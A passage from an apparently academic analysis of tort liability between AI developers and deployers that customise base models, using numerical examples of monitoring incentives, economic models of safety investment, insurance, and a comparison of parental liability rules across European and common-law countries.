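The deterrent is therefore the jump in liability when the deployer customises. Customising and monitoring halves the expected harm from 20 to 10, but raises the deployer's expected liability from 0 to 10. The deployer will customise only if doing so is worth more than 15, enough to cover 10 in expected damages and 5 in monitoring costs. Society would gain even if customising were worth nothing to the deployer, because the reduction in harm exceeds the cost of monitoring.

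In general, the size of this distortion equals the expected harm from the base model, which the deployer can avoid paying for by not customising it. A strict transfer rule therefore distorts the deployer's choice less as base models become safer. If the base model caused no accidents, the deployer would be in the same position as Shavell's driver, and strict liability on customising would give it the right incentives.

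The jump in liability under the EU's new Product Liability Directive may be smaller than it seems. If a hospital that builds a tool around an unmodified base model already counts as a manufacturer, its situation is close to the fourth row of the table, where going back to the base model does not help. A hospital that could show its monitored model was safer than the original might also never meet the directive's threshold for substantial modification.

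Fault-based liability also has a jump, at the point where the deployer meets the standard of care, and this jump encourages monitoring. Spending 5 on monitoring cuts the deployer's expected damages from 30 to 0, although the expected harm falls only to 10.

Liability for added risk removes the jump, since the deployer pays only for the extra percentage point of risk that unmonitored customising creates. Courts would find this rule hard to apply because, as Shavell points out, they often lack the information to compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. For a language model, a court could at least run the same case through a saved copy of the base model, as Hacker and Holweg suggest.

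If the court cannot tell whether the customising caused a particular accident, it could use probabilities. One in three accidents with the unmonitored model is due to the customising, so the deployer could pay a third of the damages each time. Courts have traditionally asked instead whether the defendant more probably than not caused the harm, and awarded full damages or none. Under that rule, a deployer responsible for one accident in three would never pay, and would customise without monitoring.

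The added-risk rule also does not reward the deployer for making the model safer than the original. If monitoring cost 15, the deployer would skip it and keep a gain of 2, even though monitoring would still be better for society.

### When monitoring creates evidence

Victims often cannot prove who harmed them, especially if the deployer kept no logs. Suppose victims can trace harm to the deployer's model in every case if the deployer monitored it, but in only one case in five if the deployer did not.

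Under strict liability that moves to the deployer when it customises, the deployer now expects to pay 6 for an unmonitored model, a fifth of the earlier 30. It gains 6 by customising without monitoring, compared with 0 from using the base model and −3 from customising with monitoring, so it customises and does not monitor. Under the fault-based rule, customising without monitoring also brings a gain of 6. The deployer still monitors, because a careful deployer owes nothing whatever its logs contain, but its gain of 7 is only 1 higher than it would be without monitoring.

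The other liability rules also fail to keep the deployer monitoring. A deployer that is strictly liable whether or not it customises the model stops monitoring if claimants find harm from the base model as hard to trace as harm from the customised one. A deployer that is liable only for the risk that customising adds stops monitoring too.

Under strict transfer, the deployer never monitors. It customises without monitoring if claimants can trace less than 40% of the harm from unmonitored models, and goes back to the base model if they can trace more. Both responses are bad, and better tracing alone would only move the deployer from the first to the second.

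Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that when a company is liable for its employees' crimes, monitoring them can increase its expected liability. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed the argument. Monitoring deters some wrongdoing, which reduces the company's liability, but it also helps the authorities discover the wrongdoing that still happens, which increases its liability. In their example, employees commit five wrongs if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect one in five, so the company expects to pay one penalty. With monitoring, employees commit three wrongs but the authorities detect half of them, so the company expects to pay one and a half penalties plus the cost of monitoring.

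Monitoring reduces accidents from 3% to 1%, but accidents the deployer has to pay for rise from 0.6% to 1%. Larger penalties do not help, because they increase the deployer's expected bill in the same proportion whether or not it monitors. Doubling the damages would double the gap between the two bills, making monitoring even less attractive.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes a real example from environmental regulation. The Coors Brewing Company carried out an expensive review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the violations, which the state would never have known about without the company's review, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on that disclosure.

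Some of this reasoning transfers poorly to AI. Arlen and Kraakman's monitoring works mainly by deterring employees, who may not believe that the company is listening to their calls or will report what it hears. Monitoring a drafting model works by catching faulty notes and showing the deployer what to fix, because the model does not omit fewer drugs when someone might read the log. Arlen and Kraakman class measures that prevent wrongs without making detection more likely as prevention, and think strict liability is usually better at encouraging them because the company knows its own business better than a court does.

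Monitoring a model often both prevents harm and creates evidence that could be used against the deployer. A check that blocks a faulty note from the model before anyone uses it prevents harm and leaves a claimant little evidence, while a log of errors in notes that have already gone out mostly creates evidence. A deployer worried about lawsuits could therefore test heavily before release and keep few records afterwards. This would be better than not checking the model at all, but it would miss problems that appear only in use.

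The argument also applies to developers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage leading AI companies from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. Ramakrishnan defends negligence over stricter alternatives, with qualifications, but concludes that no change to liability rules can fully solve this problem. The paper therefore concludes that regulators or independent experts must check what companies investigate.

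### Lower liability for those who look

Keeping the logs out of court would not be enough to make monitoring worthwhile for the deployer in the example. If claimants could trace only a fifth of the harm whether or not the deployer monitored, it would gain 5 under strict liability if it monitored and 6 if it did not. Monitoring would no longer give claimants evidence against the deployer, but it would reduce the deployer's liability by only a fifth of the harm prevented. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that prosecutors would ignore what a company had told them. Keeping the logs secret would also deprive an injured patient of the best evidence.

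Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest larger fines for companies that did not investigate. If the authorities discover one in five violations at such companies, the fine should be five times the harm, while a company that investigated and was certain to be caught would pay a fine equal to the harm. Since regulators often cannot see how hard a company looked, Pfaff and Sanchirico propose judging by how the violation came to light, whether the company disclosed it, and whether it took corrective action.

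Arlen and Kraakman's solution has a similar structure. A company faces a high penalty by default and a lower one if it monitors properly, investigates, and reports what it finds. The lower penalty stays above zero because companies would otherwise have too little reason to limit risky activities or to prevent harm in ways that courts cannot see. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen explains that a company that does all three would escape criminal liability but still face civil penalties.

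Applied to the deployer, their formula gives a penalty of 5,000 for each accident that claimants can trace to an unmonitored model and 1,000 for each accident with a monitored one. Expected payments return to 30 and 10, and the lower penalty for monitored models means the deployer no longer gains by not monitoring. But if these penalties apply only to customised models, the figures return to those in the second row of the table, and the deployer goes back to the base model.

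Either of two changes could solve both problems. The same scheme could cover deployers that use the base model, which would remove the jump. Or the lower penalty could be set low enough to make customising worthwhile. For example, if the deployer paid 500 for an accident with a monitored model and 2,000 for one with an unmonitored model, it would gain 2 by customising and monitoring, and nothing from either alternative. Someone else, perhaps the developer, would have to pay the other half of the patient's loss.

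Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing. They say the basic structure also suits accidents where strict liability applies, but they do not work out how it would affect private lawsuits, where damages go to the victim. Reducing damages to reward good behaviour would leave an injured patient with less money, whereas reducing a fine would not.

The United States has used a version of this approach for corporate crime since 1991. Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*, report that companies with an effective compliance programme that report wrongdoing and cooperate generally avoid formal conviction and pay less. Arlen and Kraakman thought the sentencing guidelines behind this approach did not properly reward monitoring and reporting, so the details of the discount matter.

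### Where fault-based liability goes wrong

Fault-based liability does best in the example, but with different numbers it can encourage customisation that leaves society worse off. Suppose customising is worth only 6, and the monitored model causes accidents 2.2% of the time, slightly more often than the base model. The deployer gains 1 after paying for monitoring and owes no damages, so it customises. For society, the result is 6 − 5 − 22 = −21, compared with −20 for the base model. This is Shavell's activity problem, in which the deployer takes all the care the law requires but does something that is not worth its risk.

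The loss here is 1, compared with 17 under strict transfer in the original example. It could be larger if many deployers made the same choice or if monitoring left more of the risk in place. The deployer would have stayed with the base model under any of the three strict or added-risk rules in the table.

The fault-based rule can also produce too little customising. In an example with the original accident rates, customising is worth only 3 to the hospital, because its main reason for fine-tuning is to stop the model leaving out drugs. Monitoring costs 5, so the hospital would lose 2 by customising and monitoring, and it keeps the base model. Society would have gained 8, since expected harm would have fallen by 10, but the hospital is not liable for the base model's accidents and so saves nothing by preventing them.

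All this assumes that courts know how much monitoring to require. If they require too little, deployers will do only that much. Suppose a court accepts a token monitoring programme that costs 1 and reduces the accident rate only from 3% to 2.8%. The deployer gains 11 from it, compared with 7 from proper monitoring.

If courts set the standard of care too high, Shavell's model predicts that a party will comply when the excess is small, and otherwise will take sensible care and accept that it may be liable. A deployer can also stop customising and return to the base model. In the example, customising is worth 12, so the deployer does this if meeting the standard would cost more than 12. Excessive standards can therefore lead deployers to stop customising even under a fault-based rule.

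A standard that is right for most deployers can be too high for some. Suppose monitoring costs a small clinic 15, because it has few notes to spread the expense over. The clinic would lose 3 by customising and monitoring, so it keeps the base model, although society would be 7 better off if it customised and monitored. Shavell notes that a demanding standard can be useful because it keeps out people who find care unusually expensive and are therefore dangerous. But here the standard leads the clinic to keep the base model, which is riskier than customising and monitoring.

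Courts also make mistakes in individual cases. If claimants can trace all harm, the fault-based rule is robust to these mistakes, since a diligent deployer gives up customising only if courts would find it careless in more than 70% of cases. But if claimants can trace only a fifth of the harm from unmonitored models, the deployer's advantage from monitoring is only 1, and an error rate above 10% removes it. Even without errors, the deployer stops monitoring if claimants can trace less than a sixth of that harm. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's more general model, a negligence rule also leads to too little investigation.

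Presumed fault would help with some of these mistakes, but not if the patient never finds out that a model was involved.

Uncertainty about the legal standard can lead some deployers to do more than the law requires, in case a court underestimates their efforts, and others to do less, because they might not be held liable. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on uncertain legal standards, describes the overall effect on deterrence as ambiguous in theory, but argues that less uncertainty tends to increase compliance. A clear list of required checks might therefore work better than a general duty to monitor reasonably, provided the checks were good.

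Fault-based liability also favours precautions that a court can observe. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi explain that parties will spend on visible precautions and neglect invisible ones, which do not protect them from a finding of negligence. Arlen and Kraakman similarly distinguish durable measures, such as recording equipment, from continuing human effort, which courts find harder to assess. Years after a stroke, a court can establish whether the hospital's software sampled fifty notes a week much more easily than whether the doctor who reviewed them was paying attention.

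## Economic models of developer and deployer together

In those examples only the deployer could change the accident rate. Developers can also make harm less likely, for instance by training a base model to stay reliable after customers fine-tune it. A rule that gives the deployer a reason to monitor may then take away the developer's reason to supply a safer model.

Suppose, as before, that monitoring costs the deployer €5,000 a year and prevents €20,000 of expected harm. The developer can spend €4,000 a year on a more robust model, which prevents another €6,000 of harm. Society gains if both act. If the deployer is liable for all the harm, it monitors, but the developer does not improve the model because doing so would save it nothing. If the developer is liable for all the harm, it improves the model, but the deployer does not monitor.

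Sharing the damages may not solve this, because each party then saves only its own share of the harm it prevents. With equal shares, monitoring saves the deployer 10, which is more than its cost of 5, but robustness saves the developer only 3, which is less than its cost of 4. For both to act, the developer has to bear at least two-thirds of the damages (4 out of 6) and the deployer at least a quarter (5 out of 20), so it would work if the developer bore 70% and the deployer 30%. If monitoring prevented only 12 in harm, the deployer would have to bear at least 42%, and no split would make both of them act.

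Fault-based liability has no such limit, since a court can make a careless party pay in full. But the court would have to judge how well the developer trained its model, which is harder than finding out whether a hospital sampled its notes.

A liable deployer might also pay for the extra safety. The robust model saves the deployer 6 a year, so the developer could charge up to 6 more, which would cover its cost of 4. This works only if the deployer can tell the robust model from an ordinary one.

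### When the deployer cannot see the developer's work

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a University of Barcelona working paper by De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), models one developer and one deployer, such as a doctor or an engineer. The developer privately decides how much to spend on accuracy and sets a price. The deployer decides whether to buy, receives a recommendation and can pay to check it, which exposes only some unreliable recommendations. The deployer then chooses between a safe action and a risky one that may injure outsiders. An injury damages the deployer's reputation regardless of who pays the compensation.

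If the deployer is liable, it checks the AI whenever checking is worth the cost to society, and it takes the risky action only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. However, the developer invests nothing beyond the freely available technology, because customers will not pay for accuracy they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it does invest, though less than would be best, and the deployer usually checks too little and takes too many risks. A deployer that worries about its reputation can also become too cautious. Because it knows it will not check the AI when the developer pays for the harm, it may avoid a risky action that would have been worth taking after a check.

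In the paper's numerical illustration, the risky action is worth 4 to the deployer. In 30% of cases it would cause harm of 20, and the deployer would also lose 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of unreliable recommendations, which are no better than a coin toss. With these numbers, the formulas imply that a liable deployer ignores an AI that is reliable less than about 14% of the time. Between 14% and 89%, the deployer checks favourable recommendations, and above 89% it follows them without checking. A deployer that is not liable never checks.

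If the free technology is reliable half the time, the two parties' combined gain after damages is 1.12 with the deployer liable and 0.99 with the developer liable, even though a liable developer raises reliability to 63%. If the technology starts at 80% reliability, the gains are 2.04 and 2.19 respectively. Developer liability becomes the better rule at a starting reliability of about 65%, a level at which a liable deployer would still check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves, and that deployer liability can be better only where it leads to checking.

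Another possible rule would make the developer liable only if the deployer has checked. This would give the deployer a strong reason to check, sometimes just to pass on the liability. But once the AI is good enough that the deployer doesn't bother to check, the developer would never be liable and would stop investing. The deployer must also be able to prove that it checked. A court may need to know what the check found, because otherwise a deployer that discovers a fault could go ahead anyway and leave the developer to pay.

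Better checking by the deployer leads a liable developer to invest less in accuracy. If the developer expects the deployer to catch 80% of unreliable recommendations, extra accuracy saves the developer only a fifth as much in damages as it would with no checking.

The deployer in this model never trains anything, so the results apply to monitoring but not to the decision to customise. The finding that an unaccountable developer invests nothing is extreme, since real developers want repeat business and customers can test what they buy. But tests often miss rare errors. If a hospital finds no missing drugs in 300 test notes, it can be fairly confident only that fewer than about 1% of notes omit a drug. If accuracy were fully visible, deployer liability in the model would lead both parties to do the right thing, because the developer could charge more for a better product.

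### Minimum standards along the chain

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then invests in the model's performance, and the specialist decides how much to improve it by fine-tuning. Both may invest even if one has much higher costs, because the specialist can reject a bad deal. Some specialists improve the model, some sell it as it is, and others stay out of the market.

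This game does not include any law. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) added a regulator that announces a minimum level of safety before anyone invests. They found that a weak minimum for the deployer alone, meaning one no higher than the level the two companies would have reached anyway, can make the finished product less safe than having no minimum.

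The arithmetic is easier to follow in an earlier version, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), also called *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which includes a game where the companies invest only in safety. Let *a* be the level of safety the developer reaches and *b* the final level after the deployer's work. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals *b*. If the two share it equally, their profits are:

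- Developer: b/2 − a²
- Deployer: b/2 − (b − a)²

Without a minimum, the developer and deployer each add 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. If the deployer must reach 0.49, the developer can do nothing, because the deployer will still find it just worthwhile to do all the work itself. The developer loses a little revenue but saves its whole investment. The table gives the results for this and other minimums.

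| Minimum | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by a quarter. A minimum of 0.6 raises safety, but the developer contributes only enough to stop the deployer from giving up, and the deployer earns nothing. With suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. They could not reach this result through a simple promise, because once the developer has invested, the deployer would rather add only 0.25.

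Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by Laufer, compares the weak rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but imposes no duties on their suppliers. Laufer adds that the model does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

The nearest equivalent in liability law is a fault-based rule that holds only deployers to a low standard. Even then, its effect depends heavily on what the standard measures. The minimum in this game applies to the finished product, so the deployer has to make up for whatever the developer leaves out. If the law instead required a fixed amount of the deployer's own work, the same equations would leave the developer's contribution at 0.25. A duty to sample fifty notes a week should therefore weaken the developer's incentives less than a duty to supply a model with a certain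 error rate.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that minimum standards never lower investment in safety, whether they apply to the developer or to deployers. The paper models one developer and several deployers. The developer invests in safety first. Each deployer then bargains with the developer over a fee and adds safety training of its own, and finally the deployers compete for customers. Only deployers bear the cost of accidents, and each extra batch of training data prevents fewer accidents than the last.

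Tsoy attributes the different result to the simple cost formula that Laufer and colleagues use, and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The equations suggest a more specific reason, which is how unregulated deployers respond when the developer does less safety work. In the simple Laufer game, an unregulated deployer adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, so a developer that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. The minimum changes this by forcing the deployer to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's deployers make it up even without regulation, because each keeps training until another batch of data costs more than it saves. A minimum below that point has no effect, and a higher one makes the developer's safety work more valuable to its customers.

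The timing of the bargain also matters. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fee after investing, so the deployers will pay less if it has left more of the work to them. In the Laufer game, the companies agree on their shares before they invest.

Which economic model fits better depends on whether deployers work harder on safety when the base AI model is worse. A company with its own testing team may well do so, but a clinic that runs the same short checklist on every AI model will not. Both economic models are theoretical, and Tsoy's leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. In both, a minimum standard for developers alone does not backfire, and very demanding standards can drive companies out of the market.

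### What contracts can undo

If the law moves liability between a developer and a deployer, the two can change their contract. Tsoy shows that moving part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer changes neither safety nor profits. A developer that takes on 10 in expected damages charges 10 more for its model. On these assumptions, a transfer rule for fine-tuned models would affect only the fee.

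Adding new liability raises investment if better training can prevent the accidents it covers. If those accidents would happen however well the companies trained the model, the liability works like a tax, which makes the business less profitable and reduces investment.

The result that only the fee changes depends on the parties being well informed. Deployers can see what the developer has invested, and in this version of the model the parties also negotiate how much safety work each deployer will do. When deployers cannot see accuracy, as in the Barcelona model, they cannot reward it with a higher fee. The developer could instead promise to pay its customers' damages. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over AI output may work this way, by committing Microsoft to invest more in avoiding infringement. But such a promise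 recreates developer liability by contract, with the usual drawback that deployers have less reason to check the output.

Contracts also do little to protect third parties. The hospital and the developer bargain without the patient, over the costs that fall on them. If patients can trace only a fifth of the harm, the hospital and the developer have no reason to agree on precautions against the rest. They may even gain by assigning liability to whichever is less able to pay, unless the law lets the patient claim from both.

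Bargaining power affects more than the price in these models, unlike in simple theory, and its effects go in opposite directions. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests more when it has more power, because it keeps more of the value it creates. In the simple Laufer game, weak rules are more dangerous when the developer has more power. Minimums for the deployer backfire only between 0.45 and 0.5 if the developer takes 20% of the revenue, but from about 0.3 if it takes 80%.

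Weak rules can still backfire when the parties negotiate the split. Laufer and colleagues simulated nearly 50,000 games and compared three standard ways of settling the shares, which maximised the sum of the two profits, their product, or the smaller of the two. Some weak rules reduced safety under all three, although the range of such rules was narrow and the loss modest. Rules that benefited both companies were more common.

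### Joint liability where systems keep learning

A contract that fixes responsibilities in advance is especially hard to write for a model that changes every night. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argues for making developer and deployer jointly liable for some of the harm such systems cause. The paper makes a policy argument without a formal model, and was written while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act.

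Under the proposal, liability depends on where the problem in the data comes from and whether the system keeps learning. One example is a car park whose cameras read number plates. The system needs little retraining after installation, so the developer would be responsible for updating it when a country changes its plate design, and the car park's operator would be responsible for guarding against fake plates. For a chatbot that learns from its users, the developer would still be liable for gaps such as languages that are rare in the training text. Both parties would be liable for harm caused by how people behave towards the system, such as users deliberately feeding it biased data.

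The argument for joint liability is mainly about who can fix the model. The deployer may lack the knowledge or technical access to correct a fault, while the developer cannot retrain the whole model after every complaint. Kretschmer and colleagues expect joint liability to make the two work together on faster remedies. They would also require both to correct unlawful outputs quickly, and would not let the developer pass this duty to the deployer by contract. Such a ban would still be useful despite Tsoy's result about fees, because a higher fee can compensate a developer for damages but cannot correct a model that only the developer can retrain.

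For the hospital whose model learns from doctors' corrections, this reasoning is strongest if the developer hosts the model and can inspect the data. It is much weaker if the hospital trains a downloaded copy, which the developer cannot access. Kretschmer and colleagues partly allow for this by placing liability for open-source models first on the deployer that adapts them. They also warn that too heavy a burden on developers favours large companies, which can bear legal risk more easily.

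Joint liability does not guarantee that both parties take care, either. The amount each saves by taking care depends on how they finally divide the damages. In the opening example, the developer would still have no reason to spend its 4 if they divided the damages equally.

### Limited assets and insurance

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. A deployer with assets of 200 that causes harm of 1,000 pays at most 200. In the earlier single-deployer example, monitoring reduced the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. For a deployer with assets of 200, that reduction would save only 4 a year in expected damages, less than the 5 that monitoring costs.

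If strict liability applies only to deployers that customise, those with wealth below 250 customise without monitoring, those with between 250 and 700 customise and monitor, and those with more than 700 keep the base model. The rule therefore discourages customisation by the companies best able to compensate victims.

Fault-based liability preserves the incentive to monitor somewhat better, because a deployer that monitors owes no damages. In the same example, deployers with assets above about 167 still monitor. Below that level, the damages they could pay are too small to justify the cost of monitoring.

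The law could make the developer pay whatever damages the deployer cannot. De Chiara and colleagues discuss a 2005 model by Hay and Spier in which a product's users may injure third parties. If users can pay in full and can see how safe the product is, making them alone liable gives everyone the right incentives. It may be better to hold the manufacturer liable for the shortfall when users cannot pay in full. Full joint liability has a similar effect, since an injured person can collect from the developer when the deployer is bankrupt. The developer then has a reason to charge poorly funded customers more or to require them to monitor.

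Insurance replaces an uncertain bill with a regular premium, so a small deployer can customise even if a single claim would otherwise ruin it. Its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe monitoring. For a strictly liable deployer in the same example, the premium that just covers expected damages is 10 with monitoring and 30 without. If the insurer can verify monitoring, the deployer spends 5 on it and saves 20 in premiums. If the insurer cannot, the premium is the same either way, so the deployer stops monitoring, and an insurer that expects this will charge 30.

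Insurers can restore some of the incentive by making the policyholder pay the first part of each claim. In this example, that part would have to exceed 250, which a small clinic may not be able to afford.

Compulsory insurance would stop poorly funded companies from ignoring the harm they cause, but under a strict transfer rule they would go back to the base model, just as wealthier deployers do. Under a fault-based rule, a diligent deployer needs insurance only against court errors, so its premium should be low. A policy that also covers real negligence removes much of the deployer's reason to monitor, unless the insurer checks that it does.

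Developers are harder to insure than deployers. A flaw in a popular base model can injure the customers of many deployers at once, so an insurer cannot rely on low claims from one deployer to offset high claims from another. The insurer will probably charge more than the expected damages or cap what it pays. Damages above the cap can exceed even a large developer's assets, and beyond that point liability gives the developer no further reason to take care.

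## How parental liability rules differ between countries

Children can rarely pay for the harm they cause, so every legal system has to decide when parents must pay instead. Most European countries have a special liability rule for parents, according to *Parental liability for the torts of their children* (Giliker, 2010). Common-law countries such as England generally apply the same law of negligence to parents as to everyone else.

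### France

France has the strictest of these rules. Until 1997, French courts presumed that parents were at fault when their child injured someone, but parents could avoid liability by proving that they had raised and supervised the child properly. France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, ended that defence in *Bertrand v. Domingues* (1997). In 1989, twelve-year-old Sébastien Bertrand had cycled suddenly onto a main road and collided with a motorcycle. The injured rider, Domingues, claimed compensation from the boy's father and the father's insurer. The father argued that the lower courts should have considered whether he had supervised his son properly. The Cour de cassation held that they did not need to, because parents can avoid liability only by proving that the victim was at fault or that there was force majeure, an outside event that they could neither foresee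 nor prevent.

Parents do not escape liability by leaving the child with someone else. In 2000, the court held that the child being in class at the time was not enough to release the parents. Scattolin (2025), in *Loi n° 2025-568 du 23 juin 2025*, says the same applies to holiday camps, boarding schools and a child who had lived with a grandmother for twelve years by private agreement. Parents are liable even if the child did nothing wrong, as long as the child's act directly caused the harm.

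Separated parents were an exception. If a judge had decided that the child should live with one parent, only that parent was strictly liable. The other parent was liable only if the victim proved fault, even if the child was staying with them at the time. Strict liability therefore fell on the parent who did most of the daily care, usually the mother. A transfer rule has a similar effect when it makes a deployer liable for having done more to shape a model.

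The court removed this exception on 28 June 2024. A boy had set fire to woodland, and an appeal court had cleared his father of liability because the divorce settlement placed the boy's home with his mother. In *Arrêt n° 678 B+R* (2024), the full court ruled that parents who share parental authority are both strictly liable, even if the child lives with only one of them, unless a court or public authority has placed the child with a third party. It reasoned that more and more children alternate between two homes, and that the old rule fitted badly with shared parenting and with the aim of compensating victims. A law of June 2025, *Loi no 2025-568 du 23 juin 2025* (2025), put the new rule into the Civil Code.

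### Belgium and the Netherlands

Belgium kept the presumption of fault until the end of 2024. Pütz (2024), in *La responsabilité des titulaires de l'autorité sur la personne des mineurs*, describes how judges disagreed about what counted as a good upbringing or adequate supervision, which made outcomes hard to predict. Some judges in Brussels tried to adopt the French rule on their own, but Belgium's highest court rejected this in 2015.

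The legislature then changed the law. Article 6.12 of the new Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2025 (De Rey, *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law*, 2025), makes parents liable "without fault" for a child under 16 (translation in Linklaters, *Civil Code*, 2024). Parents of a child of 16 or 17 are presumed to be at fault, but they avoid liability if they prove that no fault of theirs caused the damage.

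Pütz doubts that this defence will help parents much. The original proposal required parents of older teenagers to prove only that they had supervised their children properly, which would have been fairly easy because teenagers need less supervision. Legislators instead required parents to prove that they were not at fault in any way, so courts will still have to consider how they raised the child. Pütz thinks this is close to making parents prove that something outside their influence caused the harm, which is nearly the French rule.

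Unlike French parents, Belgian parents still owe nothing under Article 6.12 if their child trips and hurts another child without doing anything wrong.

Article 6.13 is more lenient towards schools. The law presumes that a school was at fault when a pupil under its supervision harms someone, but the school is not liable if it proves that it supervised properly. The same rule covers organisations that manage another person's whole way of life, such as youth institutions, retirement homes and prisons. Grandparents and babysitters are liable only if the victim proves that they were negligent. Since Article 6.12 makes no exception for school hours, the parents of an eleven-year-old can be liable for an injury the child causes in the playground even if the school proves that it supervised properly.

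The Netherlands divides childhood into three bands:

- **Under 14:** The child is not liable and the parents are strictly liable. VBK, a Dutch law firm, explains that this follows from their status as parents and that the child need not live with them. The rule covers things the child does, but not failures to act.
- **14 and 15:** The parents are liable unless they cannot be blamed for failing to prevent what the child did.
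- **16 and 17:** The child is liable, and the parents are liable only for their own negligence.

*Parents ordered to pay €1,700 after Amsterdam boy crashes e-bike into van* (NL Times, 2024) reports a typical case in the youngest band, involving an 11-year-old boy. When the child is 14 or 15, courts readily accept the parents' defence and rarely hold them liable, according to a Dutch parliamentary paper published by Officiële bekendmakingen. Dutch and Belgian law both presume that the parents of some teenagers are at fault, but the defence usually succeeds in the Netherlands and, if Pütz is right, will seldom succeed in Belgium. The effect of a presumed-fault rule for AI would likewise depend on what a deployer had to prove, because showing that it tested a model properly is much easier than showing that nothing it did contributed to the harm.

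A Dutch bill would have extended parents' strict liability to cover all minors. It reached the Council of State in 2006, according to Raad van State (2010), which contains the Council's advice and the sponsor's reply. The bill never became law.

### Germany

Section 832 of the German Civil Code presumes only that parents failed to supervise their child adequately, whatever the child's age. Parents avoid liability if they prove that their supervision was adequate or that the harm would have happened even with adequate supervision. The amount of supervision required depends on the child's age and character and on the danger involved.

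In the 2012 Morpheus case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered whether parents' duty of supervision includes monitoring a child's internet use. A 13-year-old had offered 1,147 music files for download on a computer his parents had given him, and record companies sued the parents. The parents said that they had set rules for using the internet and that the father inspected the computer every month. The appeal court in Cologne had used the claim about inspections against them, reasoning that a real inspection would have revealed the file-sharing programs on the desktop.

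The Federal Court cleared the parents. It held that if a normally developed 13-year-old generally follows basic rules, parents do enough by teaching the child that illegal file sharing is forbidden. They do not have to monitor the child's internet use, inspect the computer or block access unless they have specific reasons to suspect a breach.

This rule spares families constant surveillance, but parents who never look are less likely to find anything that would oblige them to act. Applied to AI, it would let a deployer test a model, put it into use and wait for signs of trouble. That might work for errors that users notice and report, but it would work badly for errors that are easy to miss, such as a drug left out of a discharge note.

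### England and the United States

In England, a parent pays only if the victim proves the parent was negligent. *Reforming the English law on parental liability* (McIvor, 1999) found that such claims were rare and seldom succeeded. Judges were reluctant to interfere in family life, and the common law generally imposes no duty to stop one person from harming another. Under the main exception, set out in the 1945 Australian judgment *Smith v Leurs*, a parent who maintains control over a young child must use that control with reasonable care.

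In English law, a parent's instruction to a child is enough to avoid liability only if the parent can reasonably rely on the child to follow it, as two cases about guns show. In *Donaldson v McNiven* (1952), a father allowed his 13-year-old son to use an air rifle only in the cellar. The boy took it outside and injured a younger child, but the father was not liable because he had no reason to expect disobedience. In *Newton v Edgerley* (1959), a father told his 12-year-old son not to take a shotgun off the family farm. The boy did so, and another child was hurt. The father was liable because he should have foreseen that the boy might disobey, and should have taught him how to handle the gun around other people.

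The victim can also sue the child, but this is usually pointless because few children have money and, since a 1998 ruling, English courts have compared a child's behaviour with that of a reasonable child, not a reasonable adult. McIvor argued that England should adopt presumed fault because its courts were unlikely to accept liability without fault.

American parents are also liable for their own negligence, typically if they had the opportunity to control the child and knew or should have known that they needed to. Nearly every state also has a statute that makes parents pay for certain harm their child causes, usually deliberately, without proof that the parents were careless. Most of these statutes cap the amount. California's cap is $25,000 per incident before adjustment for inflation, and New York's is $5,000. Hawaii has no cap. Louisiana, whose private law has French roots, makes parents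 liable for their children's wrongs more generally.

The caps protect families from ruin but leave victims to bear much of a large loss. If a teenager deliberately burns down a building worth $2 million, a $25,000 cap covers just over 1% of the damage. To recover more from the parents, the owner would normally have to prove that they were negligent.

### Why countries chose these rules

The most common argument for strict liability is that it helps victims get compensation. According to Pütz, the Belgian drafters wanted victims to be able to claim from someone who could pay, and chose parents because they are easy to identify and can buy insurance. *Cour de Cassation française, 19 février 1997*, an article on the Bertrand ruling, describes the change as strengthening the guarantee of compensation. The Dutch bill had the same purpose. In the Eerste Kamer's *Verruiming aansprakelijkheid voor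 minderjarigen*, a record of the senate debate, the bill's sponsor, Oskam, argued that 16- and 17-year-olds are liable but usually cannot pay, and that victims of younger teenagers often bear the loss themselves if the parents show they were not at fault.

This argument does not depend on parents supervising their children any better. It is weaker for AI, where it applies mainly to deployers with few assets, because a hospital or a large developer can usually pay for the harm it causes.

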